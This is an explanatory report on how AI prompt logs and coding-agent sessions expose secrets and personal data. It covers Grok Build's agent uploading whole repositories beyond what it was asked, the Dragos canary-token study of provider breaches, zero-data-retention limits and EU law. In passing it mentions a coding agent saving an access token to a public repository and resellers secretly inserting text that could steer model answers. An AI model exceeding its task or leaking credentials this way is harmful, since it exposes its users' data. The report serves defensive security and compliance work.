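If an agent reads a settings file containing a database password at turn 5 of a 40-turn session, with one request per turn, the password appears in request 5 and every later one, which is 40 − 5 + 1 = 36 logged requests. If the application, the tracing tool and the gateway each keep full requests, they store 108 copies of the password from a single reading of the file. The log also grows much faster than the conversation. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the 40 requests contain 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 turns' worth of text, or 20.5 times the length of the conversation.

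Forty requests would not be unusual in a coding agent session, since the SWE-chat sessions averaged about 111 tool calls. In the CAI logs, one GitHub access token appears 1,023 times in three sessions, and one Anthropic key appears 109 times in a single session. Resending probably accounts for much of this repetition, although the testers may also have pasted the same keys more than once.

The count can be lower. Some agents replace the early turns of a long conversation with a summary, which may or may not include the password. Some providers can store the conversation themselves, so the agent sends only the new turn. But a company that finds a password in one logged request should assume that nearby requests in the same conversation contain it too. Deleting only the record for turn 5 would leave the password in the other 35 records.

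### What the tools record by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for collecting traces and other monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines one opt-in field for the chat history sent to the model and another for the messages the model returns. Software that follows the current conventions therefore records this text only if an operator asks for it. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed tools to capture prompts but, partly for privacy, required them to offer a way to turn this off.

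Greptime (2026), which makes a database for monitoring data, demonstrates the opt-in rule with OpenTelemetry's add-on for OpenAI's Python library. One line of code starts tracing, but the developer has to enable prompt capture separately.

Prompt storage is also opt-in in LiteLLM's gateway, but Langflow keeps chat messages and traces. If a company uses both, an administrator who checks only the gateway could wrongly conclude that the text isn't stored anywhere.

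Writing one filter for all these tools is also hard. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is still marked as in development and specifies that existing tools should not switch to a newer version by default, so two tools in the same company may use different field names. In the forum post *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, zxzinn (2025) noted that Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, used its own field names for prompts and responses. A filter that removed only OpenTelemetry's standard fields would have missed them.

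### What Grok Build stored, and what it exposed

Grok Build is the name of both a command-line coding agent from xAI (since renamed SpaceXSI) and a feature in the Grok chatbot that builds web apps. A July 2026 investigation examined what the coding agent sent to xAI. A separate investigation in November examined apps that people had published with the chatbot feature.

For *What xAI Grok Build CLI actually sends to xAI*, an independent researcher, cereblab, put fake secrets in a test repository and intercepted the coding agent's traffic. When the agent read a settings file, it sent the fake password and API key to the model unmasked. It also uploaded them to xAI's storage in an archive of the session.

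The agent also uploaded files it hadn't read. In another test, cereblab told it to reply "OK" without opening any files, and it still uploaded the entire repository with its history. With a 12-gigabyte repository, the agent had sent 5.1 gigabytes to storage and only 192 kilobytes to the model when cereblab stopped the test. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting didn't stop the uploads, because it covered training and not storage. A repository's history includes deleted text, so an upload could contain a key that a developer had removed years before.

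The test didn't show that xAI trained on the uploads or that any employee read them. Uploading a copy of the repository also wasn't normal for coding agents. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex didn't do so in cereblab's comparison, though both send the files they open.

By 13 July, xAI had changed a setting on its servers, which stopped the uploads. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it had ended default retention on 12 July and would delete the coding data it had kept. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) points out that developers may still have to replace uploaded passwords, because deletion doesn't make them safe again. Elon Musk defended keeping some data, saying it helps with debugging. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* replied that a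 repository's history and secrets files are no use for that. This is a little too strong, since an old version of a file can occasionally explain a fault, but debugging doesn't justify copying every customer's whole repository.

In the November investigation, the security company Claroc looked for web apps that people had built and published with Grok. *Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 35,578 of the 37,571 apps still online (94.7%) opened without a login. Most were harmless, such as games and calculators. Extrapolating from a sample, Claroc estimated that 650 to 800 contained private data. Examples included a list of more than 3,500 hospital employees, an intensive care patient's lab results and a timesheet app with 18 accounts' passwords in its code. The investigation found no exposed prompts, session logs or repositories.

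Grok apps stay private until their creators publish them, but in the paid account that Claroc tested, the publishing screen had "Anyone with the link" already selected. Each app also got its own domain name, which ends up in searchable databases of internet lookups, so a stranger could find an app without receiving the link. Popular AI (2026) notes that nobody knows whether anyone else collected the data. SpaceXSI replied that publishing takes several steps, and took down 24 apps built by its own staff and X's, but not the other open ones. Claroc sells security services for AI-built apps, although it describes its method openly.

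*Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes the November findings to the coding agent in its headline, which makes them easy to confuse with the July uploads, which need a different response. A company whose staff used the coding agent before mid-July should replace any credentials in the repositories involved or their history. A company whose staff published apps should check each app's sharing setting and what data it contains.

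### How common sensitive content is

The published rates vary enormously, mainly because researchers count different things. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) looked for secrets in the programming conversations in WildChat.

| Study | Sample | What it counted | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 5,000 English WildChat conversations, one per IP address | Personal details, including names of people and organisations | Microsoft's Azure service, without its most error-prone categories | Over 70% of queries |
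| Mireshghallah and colleagues | The same 5,000 | Sensitive topics such as drug use or sexual preferences | GPT-4, with samples checked by hand | Almost 15% |
| *WildCode Revisited* | Programming conversations in WildChat | API keys and other credentials supplied by users | Text patterns, then a trained classifier, then a manual check | 84 conversations with 34 different keys |
| Mayoral-Vilches | 230,935 CAI sessions, March 2025 to May 2026 | Credentials in recognisable formats, pasted into prompts | Text patterns and a filter for obvious fakes | 1,059 sessions (0.46%) |

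Most of the 70% comes from names of people and organisations, and a short story with a named character counts, so the figure doesn't mean that most people reveal something private. On the other hand, some personal details had already been removed from WildChat before these measurements. Its users were also members of the public trying older models in 2023 and 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to what employees do at work today.

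The CAI study is newer and much larger. Its abstract says that testers "routinely" paste live credentials, but fewer than one session in 200 contained a recognisable credential, and pattern matching can't show whether those were live. Pattern matching also misses most ordinary passwords, so the true rate among these testers may well be higher. If a company's staff ran 50,000 agent sessions a year and pasted keys as often as the CAI testers, about 230 sessions would contain one, though office staff probably handle credentials less often than security testers do.

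The most widely quoted counts of leaked secrets come from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them and so benefits from large numbers. It counted almost 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub code from 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls this a vendor measurement and not a census, because the total depends on what the detectors recognise and how they treat duplicates. A 2026 survey cited in *Agent Authenticator*, apparently the next edition of GitGuardian's count, found 28.65 million new secrets for 2025 and an 81% rise in leaked keys for AI services. It also found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of those secrets (about 9%) were valid.

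GitGuardian's figures describe code repositories, so they can't be used as a rate for prompt logs, but they are relevant because coding agents read the kinds of files stored there. A company that scans its own repositories won't catch every secret its agents handle. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that an agent can leak a secret through temporary output that is never saved to a file the scanner checks.

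### Why masking fields isn't enough

An online shop's log might record each order as an order number, an amount and a card number. A developer can write one rule that blanks out the card number in every order, because it is always in the same field. A prompt log puts nearly everything in one or two large text fields. The company can either blank out those fields, losing what its developers need for debugging, or search the text for anything that looks sensitive.

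Pattern searches work best for secrets with a fixed format, such as API keys that always start with the same letters. A password an employee made up can look like any other word. If someone writes that the login is the office dog's name followed by 2019, the log contains a usable credential that no pattern would recognise.

Ordinary business information has no fixed format either. One WildChat user pasted a message reporting that a named person had agreed to 1.75 instead of 2.00. The detector flagged the first names but not the negotiated figure, so masking the names would still have revealed the detail a competitor would probably want.

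Patterns also flag a lot of text that isn't secret. In *WildCode Revisited*, the first search returned 1,380 conversations, but the researchers confirmed real secrets in only 111. Many of the apparent secrets were placeholders that the model had written for the user to fill in. A mislabelled string can still be sensitive, however. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that none of the strings the Azure detector had labelled as bank account numbers were correctly labelled, and that most were API tokens or similar. An administrator who turned off that category because of the errors would have missed the tokens.

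The model also rewrites what it reads, which makes personal data harder to mask. The billing system may store a customer's name and debt in separate columns, which are easy to mask, but the assistant's answer puts both in one sentence. A translation or summary changes the wording again. A sentence about the only employee in the Leeds office who is on parental leave identifies someone without containing a name, a number or anything else that a field rule could remove.

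## Do prompts stay private once a provider has them?

Once a company sends a prompt to an inference provider, it can usually rely only on the provider's promises. DeepSeek, 302.ai and Together AI have leaked prompts that they or their customers had stored. In a 2026 experiment, the security company Dragos found that outsiders can also get prompts that a provider had promised not to keep.

### Leaks of stored prompts

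In January 2025 Wiz found that anyone on the internet could query a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, without a login. The database ran on ClickHouse, open-source software suited to large volumes of logs, and held more than a million log lines, which included users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems.

The oldest log entries dated from 6 January and Wiz published its findings on 29 January, so the logs covered about three weeks. Those dates don't show when outsiders could first read the logs. Wiz's chief technology officer told Reuters that DeepSeek closed the database less than an hour after Wiz's warning, but that it was so easy to find that others probably had found it too.

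In October 2026 the security news site Cybernews reported an open storage bucket at 302.ai, an aggregator that sells access to many companies' AI models. A storage bucket is a cloud folder that its owner can make public, deliberately or by mistake. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, and that nobody had confirmed any malicious access. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, also mentions business documents. Fadilpašić (2026) puts the total at over 18 million files in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*.

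Chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, so the total is a poor measure of how many conversations leaked. Some of the logs were customer support conversations about sex dolls, with people who had probably never heard of 302.ai when they wrote to the seller.

*Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Together AI, an inference provider, leaked customers' prompts after a coding agent mistakenly saved an access token in a public GitHub repository. The token opened a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where Together AI kept samples of the prompts. Someone downloaded the samples and searched them for credentials.

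The leaked prompts were requests to three models, mostly from four days between 24 June and 14 July 2026. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) describes them as some of the prompts sent to its serverless service, which customers use without renting a machine. The notice was public by 22 November, so a customer who had sent a password on one of those days learned of the danger four to five months later. Together AI has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

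The text in these leaks was also stored in a database, a bucket or a repository, so no one had to attack an inference server to get it. If the companies had deleted the text after answering, outsiders would have found far less. Zero data retention would prevent this kind of leak if the company kept its promise and made no other copies.

### How a canary token reveals a leak

A customer normally can't tell that a provider has leaked a prompt. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026), chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, describes a way to detect some leaks from outside. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canary tokens, which are fake secrets or unique links that alert their owner when anyone uses them.

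The tokens included passwords, web links and keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), the AWS keys worked but opened only empty accounts with full logging. A thief who tried one would leave a record of the attempt.

Suppose Dragos sends a prompt containing key 1 through a router to provider X, with ZDR switched on, and another containing key 2 through the same router to provider Y. A month later, someone tries to use key 1. Dragos looks up the key in its records and finds the exact prompt, the model, the route and the privacy setting. The key has never appeared anywhere else, so someone must have obtained it from that prompt.

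The key alone doesn't show which company leaked the prompt, because both the router and provider X had a copy. Comparing many prompts can narrow this down. If keys sent directly to X also leak, and keys sent through the router to Y never do, X is probably the source.

Dragos also tried to identify the companies that handled each request. Every request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. Slightly faulty requests also helped identify the companies, because each router wrapped the next company's error message in its own. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify. Such a system might belong to an ordinary subcontractor, but customers can't check the terms of a company they don't know about.

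Use of a key is stronger evidence of theft than a visit to a link, because chat programs and security scanners open links automatically, and a model with web search may open one to answer the prompt. There is hardly any innocent reason to log in to a stranger's AWS account and try to create users.

### Attackers inside three providers

Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from three providers, in one case since mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, and Dragos has not named the providers.

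The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Dragos had sent each key in a single request to one provider, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker took every request from those periods, though not necessarily everything the provider received that month. Real customers were using the service at the same time, and Dragos concludes that the attacker almost certainly copied these customers' prompts too. That seems right, since a thief collecting all incoming requests would have had no reason to exclude them.

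Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model processed them. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies points out that this explanation is unconfirmed. An attacker who could read a log of all incoming requests, including failed ones, might have obtained the same keys.

The attacker tested some keys within hours. According to The Hacker News, the attacker then listed the accounts' stored files, searched the AWS services that hold secrets and settings, and tried to add new users to keep access. The attacker also tried to create keys for Bedrock, the service the thieves in the Wiz case had used. A company whose prompt contained a real AWS key could therefore have faced a large bill before anyone knew about the breach.

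One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers at once, because someone used secrets from both on the same rented server. On 1 November this attacker started using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, but only to check that keys they already had still worked. ARTEX's name appeared in AWS's records, but KBY Technologies notes that such labels appeared in only a small fraction of the traffic, so a defender who searched for the name would have missed most of the attack.

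At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests had been marked ZDR. Those providers may still have kept their promise not to store these requests, because an attacker already inside their systems can copy a prompt from memory, as with Bleeding Llama.

ZDR helps less the longer an attacker stays. Suppose a company sends 10,000 prompts a day to a provider that normally keeps them for 30 days, so 300,000 are in storage at any time. An attacker who gets in for one day can take those and the day's new prompts, 310,000 in all. With ZDR, the attacker gets only the 10,000 new ones, 97% fewer. If the attacker stays for 120 days and copies every prompt on arrival, the totals are 1.5 million without ZDR and 1.2 million with it, a reduction of only 20%. At least one of the attackers Dragos found had been active since July.

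### Resellers who read their customers' prompts

Some independent sellers of model access read the test prompts by logging the requests they received. They sold through an inference marketplace, which Dragos doesn't name, where the cheapest seller gets the request, so they set very low prices to attract prompts. They didn't need to exploit a flaw or bypass the marketplace's controls, because request logging is a standard feature.

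The sellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to Dragos's test servers as administrator. The same Mac was also used to test several AWS keys. One key came from a prompt that Dragos had sent through a different router, whose operator was passing some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator has told Dragos that it stopped.

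According to Cornelißen, Dragos found that some of the marketplace's cheap capacity runs on stolen keys. The marketplace therefore also sells access obtained through LLMjacking, and a company looking for the lowest price may be buying stolen access. If the stolen account has logging switched on, its rightful owner may also be able to read the company's prompts.

Sellers can also change prompts. One seller secretly added about 1,000 tokens to every prompt, according to The Hacker News. At $5 per million tokens, a customer billed for the added text would pay an extra $500 per 100,000 requests. The greater risk is that hidden text could contain instructions that change the model's answers.

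### Links opened from private prompts

A Chinese AI lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models between July and October. Among requests marked zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection", the share was about two thirds. Dragos may have sent the marked requests by different routes or at different times, which could explain the higher share.

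Dragos did not name the lab in its report, but later identified it to Reuters as MiniMax. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) dates the Reuters story to 26 November. The MiniMax case is separate from the three breaches, and identifying the lab does not reveal which providers the attackers had entered.

*MiniMax data exposure warning* (The News International, 2026) says the links were opened after two to three days, while *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) gives a range of 40 to 130 hours. In either case, some system had kept the links for well over a day after the model answered.

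The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to US companies that resell MiniMax's models. Those companies, or others they relied on, must have passed the prompts to MiniMax. A customer who chose a US company to keep prompts out of China could still have had them sent there.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, summarises MiniMax's reply of 24 November. MiniMax said that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including requests marked ZDR, stored them in security logs and opened some of them automatically. MiniMax has since deleted the stored links and switched the system off on the routes where it has confirmed the problem. It maintains that the system recorded only links and IP addresses, and says it found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or responses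 had reached anyone else.

Security software opens links to look for malicious pages, so the explanation is plausible for most of the visits. A delay of several days is odd for a system meant to catch threats, although the system may have had a long queue. But even by MiniMax's account, the company kept some content from ZDR prompts. A link can be as sensitive as a password if it opens a shared contract for anyone who has it.

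The explanation doesn't obviously cover two other events. After the link visits stopped on 22 October, someone using another cloud company's network tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts. Dragos saw this only for MiniMax's models. Someone also posted the secret link from one prompt in a chat on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Many companies use Feishu, so this doesn't mean ByteDance had the prompt. According to The News International, MiniMax didn't comment on either event.

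Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the post establishes that someone could still find the complete link more than three weeks after the request. It doesn't quite establish Dragos's conclusion that the person who posted the link was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt, because the security logs that MiniMax described would have contained the complete link without the rest of the prompt. An employee looking into Dragos's complaint might have searched those logs for the eight characters and shared the result with colleagues.

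US companies also kept links. One large provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after Dragos sent a single request to its search service. A search service has to open pages, which explains the first visit, but the later ones show that the provider had stored the address.

### How the companies responded

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many inference providers, responded to Dragos's findings on 22 November with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers from its service, took 125 endpoints off its zero data retention (ZDR) list and notified all customers who might be affected. It also stated that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

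OpenRouter counts each model a provider offers as a separate endpoint, so a provider with 20 models could account for 20 of the 125. Dragos had not caught all 125 leaking. OpenRouter removed some as a precaution, and these can return to the list once they pass its checks.

OpenRouter has not named the providers it removed. Its page links to notices from Together AI, Novita and Phala, but neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether these are the providers OpenRouter removed or the ones Dragos found breached. Not every affected provider has published a notice, so customers can't treat the list as complete.

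OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously, and is checking network routes to find providers that forward requests to others. Both would make its ZDR list more reliable, because OpenRouter can't tell from a provider's written policy whether a request goes somewhere else. However, a dishonest provider could learn to recognise the test prompts and treat them better than real ones.

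Novita, an inference provider, attributed its part in the MiniMax problem to a routing error. Cornelißen reports that Novita mistakenly sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax's own service and has warned that third parties may have read or stored their contents. Novita gave no dates for the error, so its customers can't tell which prompts were affected. The safe course is to replace any credential they ever sent to a MiniMax model through Novita.

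Atlas Cloud, another reseller, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and advised customers who had used MiniMax M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash to treat any secret in their prompts as exposed. This is stricter than necessary if MiniMax's account of the incident is accurate, but replacing a key takes little effort, and a stolen one can lead to a large bill.

### What zero data retention promises

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to routinely store prompts and responses after answering, with exceptions that differ between companies. The table shows OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms for API customers as of late 2025, and OpenRouter's settings as of December 2026. Terms change, so a company should rely on its current contract.

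| Company | Without ZDR | How a customer gets ZDR | Main exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeps prompts for up to 30 days to look for misuse | OpenAI has to approve the customer | Features that need storage, such as uploaded files and batch jobs; images flagged as possible child abuse; legal duties |
| Anthropic | Normally deletes prompts within 30 days | Anthropic has to agree to it | Features that need storage; text flagged as misuse, for up to two years; results of safety checks; legal duties |
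| OpenRouter | May send requests to providers that store data | The customer changes a setting | Depends on each provider keeping its own promise |

The exception for features that need storage is easy to overlook. ZDR can cover a clause that the contract assistant sends in an ordinary prompt. But if its developers upload the whole contract to the provider's file storage, the provider has to keep the file. A company with a ZDR agreement could therefore still have thousands of contracts on the provider's servers.

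The misuse exception may also affect some of the most sensitive prompts. An automatic filter can mistake a security team's request for help with a penetration test for an attacker's. Such requests sometimes contain credentials, as in the CAI logs. A provider that keeps flagged text for two years could therefore keep those credentials even though it deletes most of the company's other prompts.

A company's API agreement does not cover documents that an employee pastes into a personal chatbot account. It also does not cover outside services that the model calls. If an agent sends a customer's name to a search engine or to an MCP server run by another company, the recipient's terms apply to the copy it receives. A court can also order a provider to keep data it would normally delete, as one did with OpenAI in 2025.

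As with Grok Build, OpenRouter customers who turn off training can't assume that nobody keeps their prompts. Turning it off excludes providers that train models on prompts, but not those that only store them. A separate setting excludes providers that may store data, which are allowed by default. With the ZDR setting, requests go only to endpoints on OpenRouter's ZDR list.

### Who has to keep the promise?

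Suppose the company bought its contract assistant from a software firm. The assistant sends its prompts to a router, the router picks a hosting company, and the hosting company forwards some requests to the lab that built the model. Encryption protects the prompt between these companies, but each normally decrypts it before passing it on. Dragos warns that every company along the route can see the full prompt and response.

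The customer has a contract only with the software firm. Whether the router has to delete the prompt depends on the router's agreement with the software firm, and the same applies at each later step. A zero data retention (ZDR) setting is an instruction to the company that receives it. That company can choose a host that has promised ZDR, but it can't make a lab delete a prompt if it doesn't know that the host is forwarding requests to that lab. Several of the companies in the Dragos experiment, or at least their customers, were in this position.

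Each extra company also adds a chance of an ordinary breach. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 2% chance of leaking prompts in a given year, independent of the others. With four companies, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. The real figures are unknown and some companies are much safer than others, but adding a company to a route can't make it safer.

Dragos therefore recommends buying directly from the company that runs the model. Customers who need a router should choose the providers behind it themselves, check that the privacy settings change where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. Buying directly still leaves the risk that the provider suffers a breach or shares data with others. Dragos thinks that for most teams, running a model in-house makes sense only for their most sensitive work. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for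 this costs $6,950.

One advantage of a router is that it can quickly move customers away from a bad provider. OpenRouter removed three providers within days of Dragos's report. A company with direct contracts would have had to read the news, work out whether its provider was affected and move its applications itself. This advantage helps more after a leak than before one, though, and even then the router can't retrieve prompts that someone has already copied.

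### How common are these leaks?

The people and companies handling the prompts, not the models, were responsible for the privacy violations Dragos found. Schneier (2026), in *Privacy Violations in LLMs*, introduces the findings by saying that LLMs "regularly violate privacy", but the experiment can't show how often such violations happen.

The couple of hundred keys from the largest breach amount to about 0.01% of the two million prompts, but this isn't a leak rate for the market. Dragos chose which services to test and how many prompts to send to each. If it had sent ten times as many to a provider with no problems, the percentage would have fallen even though no real customer was safer. Estimating a market-wide rate would require a representative sample of providers, weighted by how much traffic each one handles. The number of providers tested also matters, because three breaches among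 20 providers is a much higher rate than three among 300.

The method also misses leaks, so a lack of alarms does not show that a provider is safe. A canary token raises an alarm only when someone uses it. A thief goes unnoticed if they read a prompt for its business content and ignore the keys, store the prompts for later, or recognise the token as bait. A provider that trained a model on the prompts in breach of its terms might never open a link or try a key.

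However, the prompts that carried AWS keys were unusually tempting, because thieves could find them by searching stolen text for keys. Most real prompts contain no credentials, so the speed with which attackers tested the keys is a good guide to what happens to a leaked key, but not to what happens to an ordinary question about a contract.

The strength of the evidence also varies. MiniMax confirmed that its systems had opened links from ZDR requests, and the operator of the router that was secretly forwarding traffic told Dragos that it had stopped doing so. The evidence for the three breaches rests more heavily on Dragos's account, because Dragos hasn't named the providers and outsiders can't check its findings against a particular company's records. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same account of the breaches as the other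 press reports, but their agreement adds little because they all draw on the same Dragos report.

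## What does the law say about keeping, deleting and reporting prompt logs?

When prompts leak, as they did from DeepSeek and Together AI, European data protection law determines whom a company has to tell and how quickly. The same law requires the company to delete personal data it no longer needs, which leaves less to leak. But companies can also be required to keep data. The EU's AI Act will require them to keep activity records from some AI systems for at least six months, and in 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted.

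### How the GDPR applies to free text

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified from it. It applies to organisations in the EU and to many elsewhere that sell to people in the EU. A sentence that names no one can still be personal data if colleagues would recognise the person it describes. Almost any company's prompt log will therefore contain personal data.

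Under the rule of data minimisation, a company may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The contract assistant needs a customer's unpaid invoices to work out what the customer owes, but keeping them in the log needs its own justification. Debugging justifies keeping the text of failed requests, or perhaps of all requests for a short time, but hardly justifies keeping everyone's prompts indefinitely.

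Under the GDPR's storage limitation rule, a company may keep data that identifies people only as long as its purpose for holding the data requires. The rule sets no number of days, so the company has to choose a period it can defend.

Free text also brings in data that the company never decided to collect. An online shop's prompt log can contain an employee's sick note, for example, even though its order database has no field for illness. The GDPR bans the use of health data and a few other sensitive kinds of data unless a listed exception applies.

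People can also ask a company to give them a copy of their data or delete it, and the company normally has a month to respond. The company can find a customer's data in an ordinary database by looking up their number, but in a prompt log it has to search for the name, its misspellings and sentences that only say "the customer", and each match may recur in dozens of later requests. The right to deletion has exceptions, including for data that the company must keep under another law or needs for a legal claim.

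The GDPR requires security that fits the risk and gives encryption and regular testing as examples. It has no checklist for AI servers, so a regulator would probably judge an organisation's security after something had gone wrong. An organisation would find it hard to defend a vector store that lets anyone read customers' support tickets without logging in.

### Reporting a breach within 72 hours

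A company has to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company also has to tell the people affected. Loss and alteration of data count as breaches too, so an attacker who deletes a database of customer records can cause a reportable breach without copying anything.

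If an administrator discovers at 5 p.m. on Tuesday that a stranger has downloaded the gateway's log, the notice is due by 5 p.m. on Friday. It should describe the kinds of data and the approximate number of people involved. Counting the customers in a table of orders can take minutes, but counting the people in a prompt log means searching a huge amount of text, and some of them may have no relationship with the company. The GDPR allows the company to report what it knows and send the rest later.

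An exposed server is harder to judge, because an open port doesn't prove that anyone read the data. European regulators' guidance treats a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred. The owner of a Qdrant store with audit logging off may never reach that certainty, and can't show that the data stayed private either. A record of who connected and what they read would help to establish whether a breach occurred, and would contain far less personal data than the prompts.

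The maximum fine for failing to secure data or report a breach is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking the basic principles, including minimisation and storage limitation, is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €40 million for reporting a breach late and up to €80 million for keeping prompts it had no reason to keep. Actual fines are usually far below the maximum.

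In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only of high-risk breaches, so companies should check the current rule before writing it into their procedures.

### Who is responsible when a provider runs the model?

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The same inference provider can be either, depending on what it does with a prompt.

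| Arrangement | Company's usual role | Provider's usual role |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs the model on its own machines | Controller | None |
| The company sends prompts through a business API | Controller | Processor |
| The provider also trains its models on the prompts for its own benefit | Controller for its own use | Controller for the training |
| An employee pastes a customer's file into a personal chatbot account | Controller for the customer's data | Controller for the account |

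A processor needs a contract with the controller, in this case the company. The processor may use the prompts only as the company instructs, and it needs the company's permission to bring in another processor. It must report breaches to the company without undue delay, and delete or return the data when the service ends. An employee's personal account normally isn't covered by such a contract.

Misuse monitoring is harder to classify. A provider that keeps prompts for 30 days to look for abuse is partly protecting its own business, which suggests that it is a controller for that copy, but many contracts treat the monitoring as part of the service.

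The rule about permission matters for the forwarding that Dragos uncovered. If a host passes prompts containing personal data to the lab that built the model without its customers' agreement, it has brought in a processor without authorisation. If the lab is outside Europe, the GDPR's restrictions on sending data abroad may also apply. The company that wrote the prompts still has to answer to its own customers. It can hold its direct processor liable for failures by processors further along the route, but only if it finds out about them.

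### The AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its high-risk category includes systems that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide on access to public benefits. It would normally cover a tool that sorts CVs, but probably not the contract assistant.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The companies that develop and use it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This exception specifically includes data protection law, so the six-month minimum doesn't simply override the GDPR.

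These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the part of the Act that regulates high-risk systems, including the logging duties. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

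The Act doesn't expressly require most companies to store full prompts and responses. It refers to "events", which must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, and these include the input data that produced a match. Since the Act doesn't specify input data for other systems, a record of events is probably enough in many cases.

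A company that uses a model to rank job applicants could log the time of each ranking, a reference to the application, the versions of the model and the system prompt, the score, and whether a recruiter changed the result. If a version turned out to be faulty, an auditor could use the log to find everyone it had ranked and retrieve their applications from the recruitment system, so the log would not need to include a second copy of each CV.

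That record would not show why the model gave an applicant a low score. If the model had given "long career break" as its reason, that phrase, which would appear only in the response, might be the only sign that it was penalising parents. A regulator could reasonably argue that a log without the response fails to identify a risk. The company might therefore have to keep all the responses or at least a sample, and the Act doesn't make clear how many.

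A company with a high-risk system still has to record the required events itself if its inference provider keeps nothing under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement.

### The court order that suspended OpenAI's deletions

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. OpenAI was promising users that it would remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

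In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop the deletions. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted to delete, or remove the users' identities. By May OpenAI had still not told the court whether it would. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order had no end date.

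According to OpenAI's statement to customers, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers. It did not affect Enterprise or Edu customers, although OpenAI stores their chats for as long as their administrators choose. The court had confirmed the Enterprise exclusion on 27 May. API customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were also unaffected, because OpenAI stored none of their prompts. However, ZDR may not always protect a customer from such an order. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to preserve log data that existed only in its servers' working memory.

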